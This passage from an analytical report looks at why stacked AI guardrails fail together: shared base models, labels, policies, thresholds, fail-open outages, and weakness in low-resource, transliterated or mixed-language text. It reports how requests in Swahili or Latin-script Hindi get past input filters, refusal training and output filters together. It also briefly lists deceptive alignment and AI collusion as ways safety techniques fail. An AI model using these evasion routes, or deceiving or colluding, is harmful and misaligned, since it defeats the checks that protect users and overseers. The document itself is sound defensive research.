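The critics blamed the quality of the work. They described a casual process with classroom programmers, called 200 acceptance tests far too few, and conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand and that the 200 cases were only an entry check. They also pointed out that their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment and 0.6% in one that NASA led. They admitted that the comparison with UCLA might be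 unfair, because UCLA may have deliberately chosen difficult test cases.

Avizienis and his colleagues also said that a newer UCLA study had produced different results, because only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults its programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that this study had counted faults and never tested whether the programs failed independently. The distinction matters because their own data showed that programs can fail together without containing identical faults.

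A third complaint was about the definition of failure. If most of the programs fail but give different wrong answers, a voter can detect the problem, and one critic argued that such a system has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson thought that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. The question hardly arises for guardrails, because a layer can miss a harmful request only by letting it through, so two layers that miss the same request have given the same wrong answer.

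The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and again found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment still has a limit that they stated from the start. It covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they did not know whether the result would extend to other problems.

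### Programs written by AI

Language models have made such experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the original missile specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200-case entry check. On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

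That is 3.7 times the expected number, a smaller excess than the tenfold one among the students. But this count treats a case that defeats two programs the same as a case that defeats twenty, so it is a poor measure of how closely the programs' failures match. The failures matched very closely. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures against an expected 2.7. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases.

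Most of this came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several vendors' models. The difficulty theory covers a common cause like this one. If a third of all the programs that agents might write contain the mistake, then θ is at least one third on every case that exposes it, and even agents working in complete isolation would produce programs that fail together.

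Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios with majority voting, and the trios averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. That gain is partly due to one very bad program. Its 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average, and two sound programs can always outvote it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) addressed the one-problem limit by testing twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded solutions that failed a few basic tests. For each remaining pair of solutions to a problem, they calculated how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above the number expected by chance. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs were significantly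 above chance.

They then looked separately at edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average score rose by 66% to 3.39, and the share of significant pairs rose to about 72%. The difficulty theory would predict this if edge cases vary more in difficulty, but part of the rise comes from the larger number of tests. Each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and going from 10 tests to 20 raises this score by about 45% even if the underlying correlation stays the same.

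Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of majority voting. Groups of three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% in groups of three. The twelve models tested did not include the largest frontier systems. The stronger models among the twelve shared fewer failures with other models, but different solutions by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

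No combination beat the best single model. That result depends on voting, where two weak solutions can overrule a strong one, which cannot happen in a veto stack.

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty solutions and found that low overlap could be misleading too. One problem had 34 faulty solutions that failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the solutions made the same mistake of judging a grid by its overall dimensions and ignoring how its contents were arranged. They might have failed together much more often on another set of tests. Two guardrail layers could likewise miss different requests in today's test set because of a weakness they share.

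None of these experiments can show how much of the correlation comes from cases that any competent builder would find hard and how much comes from habits these particular builders shared. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases partly for this reason, but each group still mixes easier and harder tests. Yang tried to separate the two sources for LLM judges that screen agent actions, and attributed between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' correlation to the difficulty of the cases, depending on how he measured difficulty and what he counted as a miss.

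## What layers have in common

Hard cases can make two layers fail together even if the layers share no parts. But guardrails usually do share parts, such as a base model, a written policy or the service they run on. A weakness in a shared part can make several layers miss a request that would otherwise be easy to catch.

### One model as guard and protected model

If a guard model and the model it protects are built from the same base model (a general language model that developers train further for a particular job), both inherit its tendencies in classifying content as harmless. A pretext that leads the protected model to treat a request as part of a novel may then also mislead the guard, so that both refusal training and the guard miss the request. Ghanem lists model lineage among six kinds of overlap that can make AI systems fail together, and says that related models tend to have nearly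 identical error profiles and be vulnerable to the same adversarial inputs.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic now uses one model in both roles. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

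These figures compare one model's verdicts with another's, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those 900. The two together let through 22 conversations if self-assessment also flags 78 of the 100 that the classifier missed, and 100 if it flags none of them, but the reported figure is 78% in both cases.

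There is still a good case for using the protected model as its own guard. A small, separate guard may fail to understand a request that a much more capable protected model can answer, whereas self-assessment improves whenever the protected model does. Self-assessment also takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so it evidently misses different things than they do, at least sometimes.

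### Shared training data and labels

Guard models from different companies may still learn from much of the same text. If that text contains few examples of some kind of harmful request, such as requests in less common languages, every guard gets little training in recognising it. Ghanem gives the example of a formal analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models, which found security flaws in at least 62% of the programs. The models made broadly the same mistakes, which Ghanem attributes to insecure code in the public material that all such models learn from.

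Labels can carry mistakes from one model to another more directly. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do it. Two guards trained on the same model's labels can average out its scattered mistakes, but if that model always labels one kind of harmful request as safe, both guards learn the same wrong rule.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how many of a model's errors carry over to another model trained on its labels. The researchers trained larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on labels from smaller ones (1 to 3 billion), using 12 pairings and 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels. On test questions that the small model got wrong and the comparison model got right, the model trained on the small model's labels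 was right 71.9% of the time. Up to 28% of the small model's errors on these questions therefore carried over, though some of these may be ordinary damage from noisy labels. The tasks were also unrelated to safety.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

An operator who wants to avoid a shared base model can buy the guard from another vendor. Ghanem argues that this changes the training procedure and part of the model's lineage but usually does not remove the overlap in training data. Three studies have measured how similar different models' errors are. None of them tested guardrails, but they did test the kind of models that guard models and LLM judges are built from.

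Any measurement of how often models agree has to account for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They therefore match on 82% of questions, so a high rate of agreement may show only that both are accurate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). If models picked wrong answers at random, they would match 12.7% of the time on the HuggingFace questions, most of which have ten options, and 33% on Helm's four-option questions. The actual averages were 42% and 60%.

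Some of the similarity comes from models having a common origin. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

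They then used regression to estimate which features are associated with agreement. On Helm, pairs from the same company matched 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often. On HuggingFace the figures were 6.6 and 5.0 points, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. A buyer who replaces one strong model with another company's strong model may therefore gain less diversity than the change of company suggests.

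In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues took the differences between each model's ratings and a person's, and measured how strongly those differences correlated between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' errors have in common, because an eccentric rating by the person would look like an error that all the models shared.

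The leaderboard figures have a similar weakness. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would match more often than random guessing predicts. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the same "wrong" answer, which could also contribute to the link between agreement and accuracy. The measure also does not translate directly into a joint miss rate, because it only covers questions that both models got wrong, and an operator needs to know how often that happens.

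Goel and colleagues use a measure that is closer to the phi coefficient. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each put an average of 70% on the correct answer to four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both draw the correct answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3% of the time, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. For yes/no verdicts from two layers with equal miss rates, CAPA equals φ.

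"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorts 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA, its measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy on both test collections. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason for the trend, but the paper does not establish what the main reason is.

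Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the small model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of favouritism and attribute it to judges accepting wrong answers when they would have made the same mistake. An output filter that resembles the model it protects could pass harmful answers in the same way.

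### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ directly. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' error rates ran from 28% to 36%, and φ averaged 0.39 across the 36 pairs of models.

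A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would give an average verdict as stable as that of k correlated ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 have an effective number of independent judges of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

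A veto stack fails only when every layer misses, so how often all nine judges were wrong is more relevant than how often their majority vote was. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. Multiplying their error rates predicts about 0.04 such items, roughly 1,300 times too few. The extra judges were still useful by this standard, because the best judge alone was wrong on 282 items. About two or three independent judges of average quality would have done as well as all nine.

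φ already corrects for accuracy by subtracting the product of the error rates. Kohli also tried to remove the effect of shared difficulty, grouping items into three difficulty bands by how much the human annotators disagreed. Within each band, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each answer for each correct label. When simulated judges voted independently at these rates, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 points better than the real panel. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same band, the average φ was only 0.06.

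Hard cases could still explain this, because Kohli's bands measure difficulty for people, and a sentence pair that people find easy may be hard for language models in general. Such an item would have a high θ in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the confusions came from labeling a pair a contradiction when the annotators had not, which suggests that the models share a habit. Some of the 51 items may also have debatable labels, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

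Pairs of judges from the same company had an average φ only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies, though the panel contained just two same-company pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a φ of 0.60. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46. On a separate task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Yang's data cover whether changing vendors helps more with gates on agents' actions.

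### Training techniques with the same weak points

A model's refusals come from training, and different training techniques can have the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe, some in wide use and some only proposals. They drew up seven general conditions under which a technique might fail:

- The technique costs so much that developers won't use it.
- AI capabilities grow very far or very suddenly.
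- Models learn early to fake good behaviour (deceptive alignment).
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment).
- Judging an output is no easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

They then argued from the existing literature, for each of the 49 combinations, whether the condition would undermine the technique. Collusion, for example, is no threat to training on human ratings, because no second AI takes part. It is a threat when one AI rates another. They decided that 27 of the 49 combinations were failures and left three as unclear:

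| Technique | How it works | Conditions that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate the model's outputs | Capability growth, deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates them by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor labels data for a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
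| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts inside the model | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability growth and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |

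Bad generalisation affects six of the seven techniques. The three techniques at the top are cheap and fit today's standard training process, but Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is highly risky because they share nearly all their failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

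The analysis is useful for deciding what to test, but not for estimating a correlation. A condition counts as a failure mode if it gives the technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so two techniques that share a failure mode may fail under that condition often or almost never. Dung and Mai attach no probabilities and call the work exploratory. Some judgements are also unsettled within the paper. For instance, the table doesn't list deception or collusion as failure modes of iterated amplification, while the text says it may be prone to both. The comparison leaves out monitoring, so it covers a model's refusal training much better than the filters around it.

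Experiments can show that safeguards expected to differ are similar. Goel and colleagues cite a finding that unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, works much like refusal training in practice. Researchers had proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training.

### The same policy, text and thresholds

An operator will naturally give every layer the same definition of what to block. If the written policy omits a kind of harm, each layer can apply it perfectly and still let that harm through. Microsoft, for example, runs both prompts and answers on its Azure AI service through filters for four main categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A request for a letter to trick pensioners out of their savings fits none of these, so neither filter is set to block it, though the protected model may still refuse. For agents, Microsoft offers checkpoints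 on the user's input, each tool call, each tool response and the final output, but all four rely on classifiers from the same content-safety service, so they don't count as four independent layers.

Ghanem makes the general point that an error in a specification passes every check that compares a product with that specification. Testing also misses the error if testers label their cases according to the policy, because they won't label the kind of request it omits as harmful. Neither the miss rates nor φ will then reveal the gap.

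Layers can also share the steps that prepare text for them. Software chooses which text to check, may cut it to a maximum length or strip out odd characters, and then splits it into tokens, the short pieces that language models process. If the harmful part of a long document comes after the cut, every layer that receives the shortened version will miss it. Clean-up can delete the characters that made a request recognisable, and an unusual spelling may break into tokens that two models both fail to connect with the original word.

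Microsoft's 2024 *Content filtering* documentation shows how one such step can determine the input to several classifiers. When an application sent a whole conversation, the system checked the latest user message for all four categories of harm. Earlier messages would normally have been checked when they arrived. But a request that was harmful only in light of earlier messages could pass all four classifiers, while the protected model received the entire conversation.

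Thresholds can cause otherwise different layers to miss the same requests. Suppose two teams each promise to refuse no more than 1% of harmless requests, and both tune their filters on the same sample of traffic. Security professionals send 2% of that traffic, and each filter at first blocks half of their questions, which uses up the whole allowance. Both teams then raise their thresholds until most of these questions pass, and harmful requests that resemble them pass both filters too. Teams that tuned on different traffic might have relaxed their filters for different kinds of requests. Microsoft lets customers set separate severity thresholds for prompts and answers, but the underlying classifiers and categories are the same.

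These effects of text preparation and thresholds follow from how the systems work, but nobody appears to have measured how many joint misses either one causes.

### Checks that let requests through when they fail

A guardrail can also miss a request because it never ran. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request "will still complete without content filtering", which engineers call failing open. The application receives the usual success code, so its developer has to look for an error message inside the response to learn that nothing checked the text. TrueFoundry lets customers decide whether a guardrail that times out should block the request or let it through. Mend's guardrail software lets the request through when a check fails to run, unless the developer changes the default.

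Failing open, or letting requests through when a check is unavailable, keeps a product working during an outage, but it can account for most of the joint miss rate. Suppose three layers each miss 5% of harmful requests independently, and all three depend on a service that is unavailable for 0.1% of requests. Each layer's miss rate rises only to about 5.1%, but the joint miss rate rises ninefold, from 0.0125% to about 0.11%, because every harmful request passes all three layers during the outage. If the layers blocked requests during the outage instead, the joint miss rate would stay at about 0.0125%, and the operator would refuse an extra 0.1% or so of harmless requests. The outages may also not be random, since long or complicated requests take longest to check.

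A timeout could plausibly let a harmful request past several guardrails at once, though there seems to be no public record of this happening. A configuration fault with a similar effect is on record. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Risk Report disclosed the 11-month gap in screening and downgraded a verdict the company had reached in February. Presumably very few of the 133 million unscreened exchanges concerned weapons, but the classifiers' miss rate for any harmful ones was 100%, whatever they had scored in testing. More accurate classifiers would not have helped, and neither would additional ones if the same configuration had left them switched off.

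## Languages and other inputs that several layers handle badly

Several layers can also fail together while running normally, because they all handle the input badly. Most guard models and refusal training rely heavily on English examples. A request in a language with few training examples is therefore likely to be hard for every layer, which gives it a high θ in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

### How one request gets past three layers

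Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Swahili, for help taking over a neighbour's bank account. The input filter first splits the text into tokens. Text in less common languages often splits into more, shorter tokens, but the filter can usually still process it. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, ran 5,000 prompts through two multilingual tokenizers and found no unknown tokens. However, the filter was trained on few harmful requests in Swahili, so it scores this one below the blocking threshold. A rule layer with English patterns also fails to match the request.

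The protected model learned Swahili from general text, which contains far more of the language than the examples developers use to teach refusals. It can therefore handle Swahili well enough to help with a harmful request without reliably recognising that it should refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example in which a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The models in that study did worse in Twi and Hausa, often misreading or distorting the request. Garbled answers are of little use, so the risk is probably greatest in languages that the protected model handles fairly well and the guards do not.

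The output filter then has to judge an answer in Swahili, with the same shortage of examples. The answer should give it new evidence, but some output guards rely heavily on the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a test with 332 pairs of English answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, and one turned harmful partway through. An early version of the guard flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the harmful one in 13.9%. It never flagged only the harmless one, and this pattern suggests that it was judging the prompt. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found a similar reliance on the request in the best guard it tested. Such a guard may pass a harmful Swahili answer because it misjudged the request, as the input filter did.

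### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79% (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). Deng and colleagues, in a study first posted the same year, found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user had no hostile intent.

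*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simply translating a harmful prompt no longer works well against newer models. But human translators raised attack success rates by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu compared with Google Translate, so poor machine translation had made the models look safer than they were.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested refusals on a much larger scale in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They sent 315 prompts in each of 10 languages to 61 configurations of models from five families, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. Between 2.3% and 28.1% of attempts got an unsafe answer, depending on the configuration. English was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English attempts and 12.3%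 of Bengali ones. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, but this explained only about 2% of its responses.

An operator therefore can't assume that every layer is weak in the same languages. A model that refuses more reliably in Bengali than in English could make up for a filter that handles Bengali badly. In low-resource languages, though, the same model more often refused a prompt on one attempt and answered it on another. Some prompts were also much harder than their language's average. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than their English versions, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The hardest prompts were often about theft, property crime or weapons.

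### Miss rates by language

Tests of guard models show more consistent weaknesses. Sabadin and colleagues ran five systems on about 140 hateful statements in each of 11 languages. All the statements were implicit, with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Native-speaking experts had written or validated them, which avoids most translation errors. Six of the languages show the range of results:

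| Share of hateful statements missed | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 42.1% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 62.9% | 29.3% | 19.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 54.3% | 18.6% | 27.9% | 24.3% | 5.7% |
| Polish | 85.0% | 45.7% | 42.1% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 100% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 100% | 18.6% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

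The three columns on the right are guard models, and all three did worst in Hindi and second worst in Arabic, even though PolyGuard's training data included both languages. The larger Qwen3Guard missed fewer statements than the smaller one in nine languages but more in Arabic and Hindi, so its better average score doesn't show that protection got worse for the speakers who already had the least.

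The experts wrote the statements from only about 20 templates per language, so small differences in the table mean little. But the larger Qwen3Guard's gap between English and Hindi is 68.6 percentage points, far more than the gap of about 23.5 points that chance would produce between the best and worst languages. The test also used the guards for something other than their main job, judging requests to a chatbot. However, none of the 11 languages is truly low-resource, so speakers of smaller languages may fare worse.

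All three guards also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language. An operator who monitored only false refusals would wrongly conclude that the guards worked best in Hindi.

Other comparisons mostly report F1, a score that combines recall (the share of harmful cases caught) with precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful). *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards in English and 10 African languages. The 8B Qwen3Guard scored 63.7 in English and 41.8 in the African languages, and the 120B gpt-oss-safeguard scored 95.1 and 52.0. PolyGuard scored slightly higher in the African languages, at 60.9 compared with 58.3 in English.

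Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and an automatic scorer rated them. Native speakers of four languages then checked 20 samples each to set a minimum score. The researchers discarded everything below it, including all of the Tumbuka text, and kept 2,307 test cases. The filter removed bad translations, but it also removed more text in the languages that machines handle worst, so the remaining cases may be easier than real traffic.

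An F1 score can also hide how often a guard misses harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that when Llama Guard 3 flagged a prompt in one multilingual test set, it was right 96% of the time. But it missed 42% of the harmful prompts in that set, and 71% in another. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives miss rates for its own multilingual guard on 1,709 conversations that each appear in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. Its average miss rate was 7.5%, and ten of the 17 languages were non-English European languages with miss rates near 6%.

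A guard's performance in a language also depends on the type of harm. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8B Qwen3Guard on its strict setting had F1 scores between 85.7 and 89.8 on prompts in nine widely used languages, and its Arabic score was 85.9. The same model missed 63.4% of implicit hate in Arabic. A guard can evidently recognise blunt requests in a language and still miss subtle ones.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolated the effect of language by translating only the user's instruction and leaving the agent's actions and the correct verdicts unchanged. They tested 19 guards on 1,220 steps from 58 instructions in German, French and Turkish, and some of them in Swahili and Amharic as well. Gemini 3.8 Flash translated the instructions, and two other models compared the translations' meaning with the original. A person then read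 every German, French and Turkish version, but nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic.

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more unsafe actions in other languages than in English. Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, missed 46% of unsafe steps in English and 53% in Amharic. Several guards with 12 billion parameters or more blocked more safe actions instead. An unfamiliar language can therefore cause false refusals, misses or both, depending on the guard.

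### What two guards miss together

None of these studies reports how often two guards missed the same case. Sabadin and colleagues released every system's verdict on every statement, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger released 489,000 verdicts, so someone could calculate it. Until someone does, weak performance by several guards in one language suggests that they miss the same cases but usually doesn't prove it.

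Hindi in Latin letters is an exception. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77.1% of the 140 statements, and PolyGuard missed 40.0% of them. These rates add up to 117.1%, so at least 17.1% of the statements, about 24, must have got past both guards. The joint miss rate can't be above 40.0%. If the two guards' misses were independent within this set, it would be 0.771 × 0.400, or 30.8%. The same calculation for English gives 0.086 × 0.007, or 0.06%, but that figure is very rough because PolyGuard missed only one English statement.

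Now suppose that an operator puts these two guards in a veto stack, and that 99% of the harmful messages are in English and 1% in Hindi. Assuming independence within each language, the joint miss rate is

0.99 × 0.0006 + 0.01 × 0.308 = 0.0037, or 0.37%

Across all messages, the guards' individual miss rates are 9.3% and 1.1%. Multiplying them gives a combined miss rate of 0.10%, which is 3.6 times too low. The whole difference comes from both guards being weaker in Hindi, because the calculation assumes no other dependence between them.

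A joint miss rate of 0.37% may still look acceptable. But it combines a rate of 0.06% for English with one of 30.8% for Hindi, and the 1% of messages in Hindi account for 84% of the joint misses. The overall figure reveals even less when the language is rarer:

| Share of harmful messages in Hindi | Product of the overall miss rates | Joint miss rate | Share of joint misses in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
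| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 34% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.37% | 84% |
| 5% | 0.32% | 1.60% | 96% |

In the top row, multiplying the miss rates gives nearly the right total, but almost a third of harmful Hindi messages still get through. The share in the first column can also grow quickly if hostile users discover which language evades the guardrails. These rates are for implicit hate speech and would probably be lower for blunter requests in both languages.

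### Transliterated text

Transliteration means writing a language in another language's script, as many people do when they type Hindi in Latin letters. This problem is separate from a shortage of text in the language. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but a guard that learned it in Devanagari, its usual script, may not recognize the same words in Latin letters. The word list in the test by Sabadin and colleagues contained Hindi words in Devanagari, so it matched nothing.

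Darapaneni and colleagues expect input and output classifiers to both misread Telugu written in Latin letters, but they did not measure this. The weakness is not universal, since the toxicity classifier in the table missed only 18.6% of the Hindi statements. If its misses were independent of PolyGuard's, the two would jointly miss 7.4%, compared with 30.8% for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard. But the toxicity classifier also flagged 57.7% of the harmless Hindi statements.

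Research on attacks finds that a language's usual script matters more than its size. In *Minionese* (2026), transliterated requests had very high success rates in languages such as Korean and Hindi, but close to none in French and Yoruba, which already use Latin letters. These rates were measured against the models themselves, so they are weak evidence about separate filters. For Urdu, however, *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that models gave more consistent verdicts on hate speech in Latin letters than on text in the Urdu script, perhaps because the Latin spelling shares more tokens with English. That comparison used only one dataset for each kind of text, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong. An operator would have to test each script separately to know which result applies.

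### Mixed-language text

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A guard may work well in both languages and still miss a request whose meaning depends on words from each. Every training example for the multilingual HaloGuard is in a single language, and the paper acknowledges only partial coverage of mixed text. Systems that first detect the language and then choose a matching threshold or translator have a further problem, because no single choice suits a mixed sentence.

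Text that mixes languages is a problem even when the languages are widely used. *Minionese* found that plainly translated attacks succeeded more often in rarer languages, but mixed-language attacks had moderate to high success rates at every level of rarity. The finding again concerns the models' refusals.

Good test sets for text that mixes languages are scarce, and model-generated ones may be unrealistic. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found that a model asked to mix English and French mostly wrote sentences that bilingual people could understand but would not naturally produce. A filter's miss rate on such sentences may differ from its miss rate on text that bilingual people actually write.

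### When the grader fails too

Researchers usually measure misses by having another model judge whether an answer was harmful. If that grader is weak in the same language as the guards, it records a miss as a success. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) tested two guard models as graders against human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts in each of several languages. One grader agreed with the human labels on 100% of the Korean answers and 70% of the Swahili ones. The other agreed on 88% and 64%. The human labelers read Korean translations made by GPT-5, so translation errors may explain part of the difference.

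Suppose 100 harmful Swahili answers reach an output filter, which misses 30 of them. If the tester grades the answers with the same model and threshold as the filter, the grader will also call those 30 safe, and the test will report no misses. A different grader with a similar weakness would find only some of them. Languages with high true joint miss rates could therefore have the lowest measured rates.

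Stronger graders do better, but checks of their accuracy have been limited. GPT-5.2, the grader in the study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, reached the same safe-or-unsafe verdict as human evaluators in 93% to 97% of 300 cases. The sample had only 30 answers per language, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for most of the languages. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o's agreement with bilingual reviewers was about 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes from a multilingual testing exercise that people still need to check automatic graders, especially on subtle harms.

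Many languages have no safety dataset on which to test guardrails. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counts only about 25 combinations of a safety dataset and a language, nearly all in better-resourced languages, and calls coverage of less-resourced languages "effectively nonexistent".

### Translating before filtering

Translating every request into English and checking it with good English filters could help a great deal, but it makes all the filters depend on one translator. Native speakers who reviewed 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts for Zhang, Patel and colleagues rated 40 as badly translated, although the dataset's makers had described the translations as native. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming it. English filters would all correctly pass that sentence, but the protected model receives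 the original and could still answer the real request.

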